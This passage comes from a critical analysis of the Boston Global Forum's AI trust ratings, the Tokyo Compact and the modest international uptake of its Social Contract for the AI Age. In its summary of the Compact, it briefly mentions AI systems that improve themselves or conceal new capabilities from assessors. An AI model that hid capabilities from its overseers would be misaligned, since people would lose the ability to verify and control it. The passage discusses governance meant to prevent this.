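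The Forum describes the rating as "evidence-weighted rather than self-declared". The process supports this description because, after a four-week self-assessment, an accredited laboratory, a separate auditor and a panel of experts would spend another twelve weeks on the system. However, the scoring guide allows a 5 or 6 for a standard that appears to be met but has not been independently verified. A 6 on every standard would give a total of 60, enough for "Conditionally Trusted".

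### Rating institutions and countries

The AIWS Trust Index applies the same approach to institutions, sectors and countries. For an institution, the average rating of its AI systems counts for 40%, the quality of its governance for 25%, public trust for 20% and improvement over time for 15%. The Forum wanted to reward organisations that are getting better, so one whose ratings rise from 55 to 72 in two years may overtake one that stays at 70. This gives weak organisations a reason to join. But a patient choosing a hospital would want to know how trustworthy it is now, and the index mixes that with how much it has improved.

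Ratings of the AI systems used in a country make up 25% of its score. Regulation, institutional governance and trustworthy civic information count for 20% each, and public and democratic trust for 15%. A country that scores 75 or more becomes a Full Partner in the Trusted Order, 60 to 74 an Associate Partner, and 45 to 59 an Observer. Full Partners must also have basic defences against deepfakes and other false information.

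The Social Contract had reserved enforcement for democracies. Under the new index, a country could score zero for public and democratic trust and still reach 85. Other parts of the index would penalise many authoritarian states, for example through questions about independent regulators, but democracy is no longer a condition of entry. The white paper names Vietnam, a one-party state, among the trusted partners, and the Forum plans to test the national index on Vietnam and Japan in 2028.

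The white paper already gives expected scores of 65 to 78 for Japan and 45 to 60 for Vietnam. Publishing expected results is odd for a test meant to show whether the index works. Some of the evidence for Vietnam also involves Nguyen's own work. Under institutional governance, the Forum cites the distribution of his book *Remaking the World* as a sign of awareness in the National Assembly. Under civic information, it cites VietNamNet, a news service he built. Governments could contest their draft scores before agreeing to final ones. Outside academics would review the agreed scores before the Forum and the governments published them in joint reports, but requiring governments to agree to their scores gives them some power over the results.

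### The Trust Passport and its enforcement

A T1 system would be eligible for a Trust Passport, a certificate summarising its rating, approved uses, audit status and route for complaints. Partner countries would accept the passport instead of repeating the assessment, subject to their own laws. This could save a lot of money for a company selling medical software in ten countries, but only if regulators accept the Forum's rating, and no regulator has announced that it will.

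The Forum acknowledges that it "does not have legal authority". It would rely on public scores, a permanent register of violations, exclusion from benefits and referrals to regulators. These rules settle several questions that the Social Contract left open. In the hiring software case, a member that refused a scheduled audit would get 30 days' notice and then drop to Observer, with a flag on the public dashboard. Elsewhere, however, the white paper makes refusing an audit grounds for immediate suspension. The milder penalty also oddly benefits the company, because Observers do not have to publish a rating and cannot be suspended. A company could avoid even this penalty by leaving, without legal penalty.

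A Standards Board of 17 members would maintain the standards. Six of them signed the Social Contract: Dukakis, Nguyen, Patterson, Pentland, Choucri and Lagumdžija. Nemitz and Damodaran are also on the board. The Forum says it has no vote as an institution, but Nguyen chairs the board and Dukakis is its honorary chair. Two other members also represent the Forum, Yasuhide Nakayama in Japan and Taiwan and Yossi Katribas in Israel and India.

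The voting rules limit the founders' power. Dukakis does not vote on technical matters, and Nguyen votes only to break ties, so a major technical revision needs 12 of the 15 ordinary votes. An audit panel would check for conflicts of interest, although the board appoints the panel. The schedule is hard to understand, because the first Trust Passports are due in June 2029, three months before the board's inaugural meeting in September.

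### The pilots

The Forum planned to rate four real AI systems in 2026, one each from a hospital network or health agency, a Vietnamese public agency, a technology company and a financial institution. Sensibly, it set the criteria for success in advance and promised to publish critical findings from outside reviewers. The criteria included a correlation of at least 0.80 between different assessors' scores and an average of no more than 40 person-days of work for each organisation.

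One of the tests could not work as written. It requires a "significant positive correlation" between a system's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) and its evidence score for truthfulness. A system that makes up more should score lower, so the correlation ought to be negative. Four systems are also too few, because a correlation across four data points has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Some of the systems may not generate text at all.

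The Forum found partners quickly, mostly in Vietnam. In March 2026 Vietnam Report and Media Tenor International, a media analysis company, endorsed the architecture and agreed to help implement it, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Vietnam Report and Media Tenor Endorse AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026). Both stood to gain work from it, since, for example, the index for institutions includes a score for media sentiment.

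At a one-hour working lunch at Harvard Business School on 13 May, the Forum then agreed on a roadmap for a trust dashboard, the rating and the index with Huynh Quang Liem, chief executive of the telecommunications group VNPT. All three are "expected to be piloted" within VNPT's own systems, according to the Boston Global Forum's *VNPT to Pioneer AIWS Trust Infrastructure for Vietnam and ASEAN* (2026). The partnership is not at arm's length, because Nguyen spent 21 years in VNPT and Vietnam's postal and telecommunications sector, and the company would help develop the rating that assesses its own products.

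The Forum's schedule called for the four pilot organisations to sign up by the end of March 2026 and discuss their results at a workshop in October, with a report to be published by the end of December. It is unclear whether any of the four assessments has taken place. The Forum has announced partners and plans but has not announced a rating of any actual system.

### The Tokyo Compact and after

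On 12 June 2026, the Forum presented the architecture at Interop Tokyo, a technology conference in Chiba, Japan, and proclaimed *The Tokyo Compact* (2026), a founding charter for what it now called the AIWS Trust Order. Many of the charter's 22 articles restate the white paper in constitutional language, but four address dangers that the Social Contract had left out.

Article 7 declares "Trust Supremacy", meaning that trust takes priority over further capability if AI advances faster than people can verify and control it. Article 8 applies this to systems that can improve themselves. People must decide whether, how far and how fast a system may do so. A system that exceeds the capability its assessors have verified loses its trusted status until they recheck it. Concealing a new capability is the gravest violation. Article 14 covers groups of AI systems that become dangerous by acting together.

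Article 13 provides for a "Trusted Pause", a temporary halt to training, scaling or deployment that partners would agree on in advance. The argument for it is sound, because a developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, and a neutral body could help them stop together. The article does not specify what measurement would trigger a pause, who would call it or how anyone would check that training had stopped. Participation is voluntary, and the pressure to comply comes from the value of trusted status, which is currently close to nothing for a leading AI developer. The companies listed as participants include several Vietnamese property and industrial firms and a tea company, and none of the listed companies develops frontier models.

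States, institutions, companies and individuals can all join the Compact, but the charter lists no state that has done so. It carries the names of conference participants but no signatures, and it includes the words "to be adopted". Nakayama, a member of Japan's House of Representatives and the Boston Global Forum's representative in Japan, read it aloud. The Forum's *Tokyo, 12 June 2026* (2026) says this turned the Order into "a covenant declared". In *Japan's Leadership in Building Trust Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the Forum then told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that Japan had "publicly affirmed its readiness to help lead" through Nakayama's remarks, although a single legislator cannot commit the country.

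The Forum launched a Trust Order Board on the same day, with Nakayama as chair for Japan and the Global South. The Compact puts this board in charge of the Trust Standards, a job the white paper had given to the 17-member Standards Board three months earlier. It is not clear whether the new board replaces the old one. The Forum also named Vietnam Report as its first implementation partner and promised the first "living results" in Asia in 2027.

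On 4 July, the 250th anniversary of American independence, the Forum proclaimed another text, the Boston Declaration, on the primacy of the human person. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston*, an essay published after the NATO summit of 7–8 July, used the declaration to argue that the United States should be the steward of the most powerful AI. It argued that power over such systems will be concentrated in any case, so it is safer with a country whose constitution has constrained power for 250 years, and that allies would follow out of confidence in American principles. This is hard to reconcile with the Tokyo Compact, which had promised less than a month earlier that the Order would "belong to no single nation". A country outside the American alliance system would have good reason to ask whether joining meant accepting American stewardship.

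## How much attention and uptake the proposals received

The Boston Global Forum wrote in *2020 — Social Contract for the AI Age* (2025) that the contract had "shaped early international discussions on democratic AI governance", but did not name any of those discussions. The only outside evidence it cited was that leaders at the 2025 UN General Assembly had called for urgent action on AI governance. The Forum took these calls as a strong reaffirmation of the contract's relevance, although leaders could have made them without having heard of the contract. By December the Forum was making a larger claim, describing the initiative in *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age (2019–2020)* (2025) as "one of the seminal moments" in AI ethics and global policy.

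The Michael Dukakis Institute's launch announcement, *The Social Contract for the AI Age, completed and officially launched*, also called the text "the first social contract in the digital, Internet and AI era", but the idea was older. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) already had "the Algorithmic Social Contract" in its subtitle. Snyder Caron and Gupta used the term in *The Social Contract for AI* (2020), three months before the Forum's final version. They meant an unsigned contract that arises when enough people in a society agree to adopt AI, which depends on whether they accept its purpose, methods, risks and benefits. The Forum's text may still be the first to list rights and duties for named parties.

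### Press coverage

The widest coverage came from Associated Press' *Dukakis* (2018), a wire story published that August. It ran in papers as far apart as the Daily Hampshire Gazette in Massachusetts and the Alva Review-Courier in Oklahoma. Most of it concerned the use of AI in American government and Dukakis's old reputation as a technocrat. It mentioned the proposed UN body but not the model's seven layers, which the Forum had presented four months earlier. In the story, Dukakis laughed at the idea that anyone could teach AI to be ethical: "Machines aren't going to deal with that kind of thing." His remark is hard to reconcile with the model's second layer, which requires AI systems to be honest and to foster tolerance.

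That story came out two years before the Social Contract, which seems never to have had comparable coverage. A web search for the title *Social Contract for the AI Age* returned 20 results, none of them from a large news organisation. Two searches of recent news, for the contract and for the AIWS Trust Order of 2026, found no article about either. Politico quoted one signatory, Marc Rotenberg, in March 2021, but about China's AI policy rather than the contract. The Forum publicised the quotation in *Michael Dukakis Institute on Politico about Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

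Smaller outlets covered the proposals in more detail. Jaura's October 2020 article dealt directly with the contract and drew on comments about it by Nguyen and Pentland. *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance* (Weldon, 2025) is a profile of the Forum written for a trade body, the Global Association of Risk Professionals. It names the contract as one of many concepts, including a planned AIWS Bank, and its only judgements of the Forum's work come from Dukakis, Nguyen and Nakayama. John Cabot University in Rome published *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative*, which reported on a Forum award ceremony, because one of its institutes was joining the Global Alliance for Digital Governance.

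Coverage in Vietnam was mainly about property. Viet Nam News' *NovaWorld Phan Thiet, a global model city initiative to honour UN centenary* describes a 1,000-hectare resort costing nearly $5 billion, with a theme park, a golf course and a beach club. It lists AIWS City among the things that would draw conferences there. The article quotes Dukakis on AIWS Rewards but does not mention the Social Contract, whose standards the city was meant to demonstrate.

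Even the people who wrote the contract did not always promote it. At the end of 2022, three of them wrote an opinion article for the Boston Business Journal about the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding recommendations. The version that MIT republished, *Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI 'Bill Of Rights' Must Be Global* (Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland, 2023), welcomed the blueprint and argued that the world needed something similar. It did not mention the global list of rights for the AI age that the three had published two years earlier. Instead, it recommended the Global Alliance and four principles, including the precautionary principle, which the final contract had left out.

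### Scholarship and inventories of principles

Choucri cites the contract in *Framework for AI Global Accord* and wants the UN, governments and companies to support it. She signed the contract herself, so this is not independent evidence of interest. A search of the main preprint server for AI research, using the names of the contract, AIWS and the Forum, returned four papers, none about the proposals. No known citation comes from outside the Forum's circle, but the server holds little law or political science, so scholars in those fields may have cited the contract elsewhere.

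Inventories of AI principles are a fairer test of the 2018 model, because their compilers set out to collect all such principles. One of the largest is the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decisions. It lists 167 guidelines, none of them from the Forum, the Dukakis Institute or AIWS. The bar for inclusion was low enough to admit the AI principles of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that calls itself a republic, and an oath with no organisation behind it. The inventory also includes the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* of 2018, which Rotenberg helped to draft, according to the World Bank's *Marc Rotenberg*.

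AlgorithmWatch relied partly on outside contributors, so the seven-layer model's absence from its inventory suggests that few people knew of the model, not that experts had read and rejected it. The inventory can't show how much attention the Social Contract received, because AlgorithmWatch last updated it in April 2020, five months before the contract's final version. The contract's trouble with enforcement was common, however. The compilers found only a few guidelines with any mechanism for oversight or enforcement.

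### Governments, companies and the UN

The Forum and its partners asked for formal support. Soon after the Policy Lab of September 2020, the Dukakis Institute published *Governor Michael Dukakis and President Vaira Vike-Freiberga invite thinkers, leaders, and innovators*, an open invitation to sign the contract. It is unclear how many people signed. That December, Dukakis wrote that the institute, Club de Madrid and UN Academic Impact would "seek commitments from national government".

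There is no sign that any government, company or UN body adopted the proposals. The 20 search results for the contract's title include no page from a government or a UN body. A general search could miss a passing reference in a ministry's paper, but the Forum's own 2025 list of the contract's global impact is stronger evidence. It includes no government or company that adopted the text, although the Forum publicises events as small as a working lunch. The strongest institutional backing is still that of Club de Madrid at the 2020 Policy Lab.

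The earlier proposals got no further. A photograph in Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Standards and Practice Committee* shows Dukakis handing the 2018 report to Canada's consul general in Boston, David Alward, but accepting a report does not commit a government to anything. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* expressed only the hope that G7 and OECD governments would consider applying its ethics index.

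The Forum's awards can make it look closer to governments than it is. Since 2015 it has given its World Leader for Peace and Security Award to Angela Merkel, Shinzo Abe, Ban Ki-moon and Ursula von der Leyen, among others. The December 2021 winner, Andreas Norlén, the speaker of Sweden's parliament, gave a keynote at the launch of an action plan for a global AI law, according to John Cabot University. His speech was a prizewinner's courtesy to the host and did not commit the Swedish parliament, which would have to vote. Nguyen's statement to Weldon that the Forum has "partnerships with G7 nations" needs similar caution, since the profile does not identify an agreement with any of them.

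### The Center for AI and Digital Policy

The most successful organisation to come out of the Forum's circle is a centre that no longer belongs to it. On 1 July 2020 the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced that Rotenberg, who had recently left the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group in Washington, would launch the centre at the institute. It would promote the Democratic Alliance on Digital Governance and assess how countries dealt with AI, and these assessments became its best-known work.

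Its first index of countries appeared in December 2020 as the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), subtitled *The AI Social Contract Index 2020*. The Forum promoted it in *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) as a "year-long assessment". The centre was then five months old, and Rotenberg wrote in the index's preface that volunteers had put it together "in a few months".

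The Michael Dukakis Institute designed an index of governments in 2018. Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) planned to present it at a festival in 2019, according to *AIWS Report about AI Ethics*. In *The concept and criteria of the AIWS Ethics and Practices Index*, the institute said it would judge governments by "the standards of the moment" and expect more of them as AI law developed.

Dukakis's institute sponsored both indexes, but the second does not seem to have grown out of the first. Rotenberg traced the second index's approach to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of national privacy practices that advocates had started almost thirty years earlier. The centre took the index's norms from the OECD's AI principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In his foreword, Dukakis called it "the first methodology to evaluate and rank" national AI policies, which suggests that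 the institute had not completed the earlier index.

According to the foreword, the index would also measure progress in getting governments to commit to the Social Contract. Later editions dropped "Social Contract" from the title, and the index no longer measures this progress. The 2026 edition's twelve metrics include whether a country has carried out the OECD principles, has an independent AI agency and lets the public take part in making policy, but none concerns the contract.

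In March 2021 Politico still placed Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy at the Dukakis Institute. The centre now describes itself as independent, though it is unclear exactly when the two separated. In its history of the index, the centre dates the first edition to 2021 and presents it as the centre's work alone.

The index covered 50 countries in its February 2022 edition, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022), and 80 by 2025. The sixth and latest edition came out in Washington on 9 April 2026. It covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages and had 1,483 contributors, according to Rotenberg's *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026). Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are in the top of its five tiers, and the United States is in the third.

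Some of the praise for the index comes from people who worked on it. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* quotes Pam Dixon, who contributed to two editions. Outsiders also use the index. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* cites it beside Freedom House's survey of internet freedom. Four days after the launch, Whitford (2026) reported in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* on the US position in "a prominent annual report", almost certainly this one. The Dukakis Institute deserves credit for first hosting the project, but the contract itself contributed little beyond a subtitle.

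### The contract's demands and later events

The contract's three main demands on others were for a UN convention, a UN agency and an alliance of democracies. None had been met by December 2026.

The closest equivalent to the convention is the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and the UN. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel signed it in September 2024, according to George Washington University's *US, UK, EU and Israel Sign First Legally Binding International Treaty* (2024). The treaty requires governments that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights and to provide remedies for harm. Countries outside Europe may join. Rotenberg counted 45 countries that had signed or ratified it by May 2026, including the EU's member states, but wondered whether enough would ratify it for it to take effect. He also reported that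 the Trump administration had withdrawn from work on the treaty.

The contract probably didn't inspire this treaty, because Peggy Valcke was already describing the council's work on AI and human rights at the Policy Lab a week after the contract's final version. A more plausible connection is through Rotenberg, a signatory whose centre campaigned for the treaty and, by his account, contributed to the drafting. That would show his influence, but showing the contract's own influence would require tracing a provision of the treaty back to it. The contract's most distinctive ideas, such as data cooperatives and AI assistants as a centre of power, are not in the treaty.

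In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to give advice on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others meet to talk. Neither can inspect a company or penalise a government, so together they fall well short of the agency that the contract called for. Both came out of the work of an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, and member states agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

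The third demand has fared worst. The Forum replaced the planned alliance of states with a network, and the United States, which it had listed first among the founders, has since turned away from joint rules.

*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His call resembles what Dukakis wanted in 2018 and the contract demanded in 2020, and it confirms that governments had not yet built such a framework. That June, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) had found that efforts to keep AI safe and under democratic control were falling behind the technology.

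The resemblance is weak evidence of influence because many people have had the same idea, and anyone worried about a dangerous technology that crosses borders is likely to think of a treaty and an inspection body. For example, Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, called for a global agreement in Newsweek nine days after Guterres. He built on a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI capabilities and, like Dukakis in 2018, cited the control of nuclear technology as a precedent.

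*The Rise of Trust in the AI Age*, which the Forum published on 21 June 2026, says that the United States suspended foreign access to its most advanced AI models in mid-June. At the G7 summit in Évian, representatives then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let vetted allies and companies use them. The Forum wrote that the international community was "now arriving at the very questions" that its Trust Architecture had addressed in March.

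The article concedes that the two schemes "are not the same thing". The G7 was discussing who may use the most powerful models, while the Forum wants standards for AI in general. The article also reports that allies had just lost access and wanted it back, which is enough to explain the G7 debate whether or not anyone in Évian had read the white paper. It quotes no delegate who mentioned the paper. A shared word like "trusted" is not evidence that the Forum influenced the G7, though a G7 draft that admitted partners by their AIWS Trust Rating would be.
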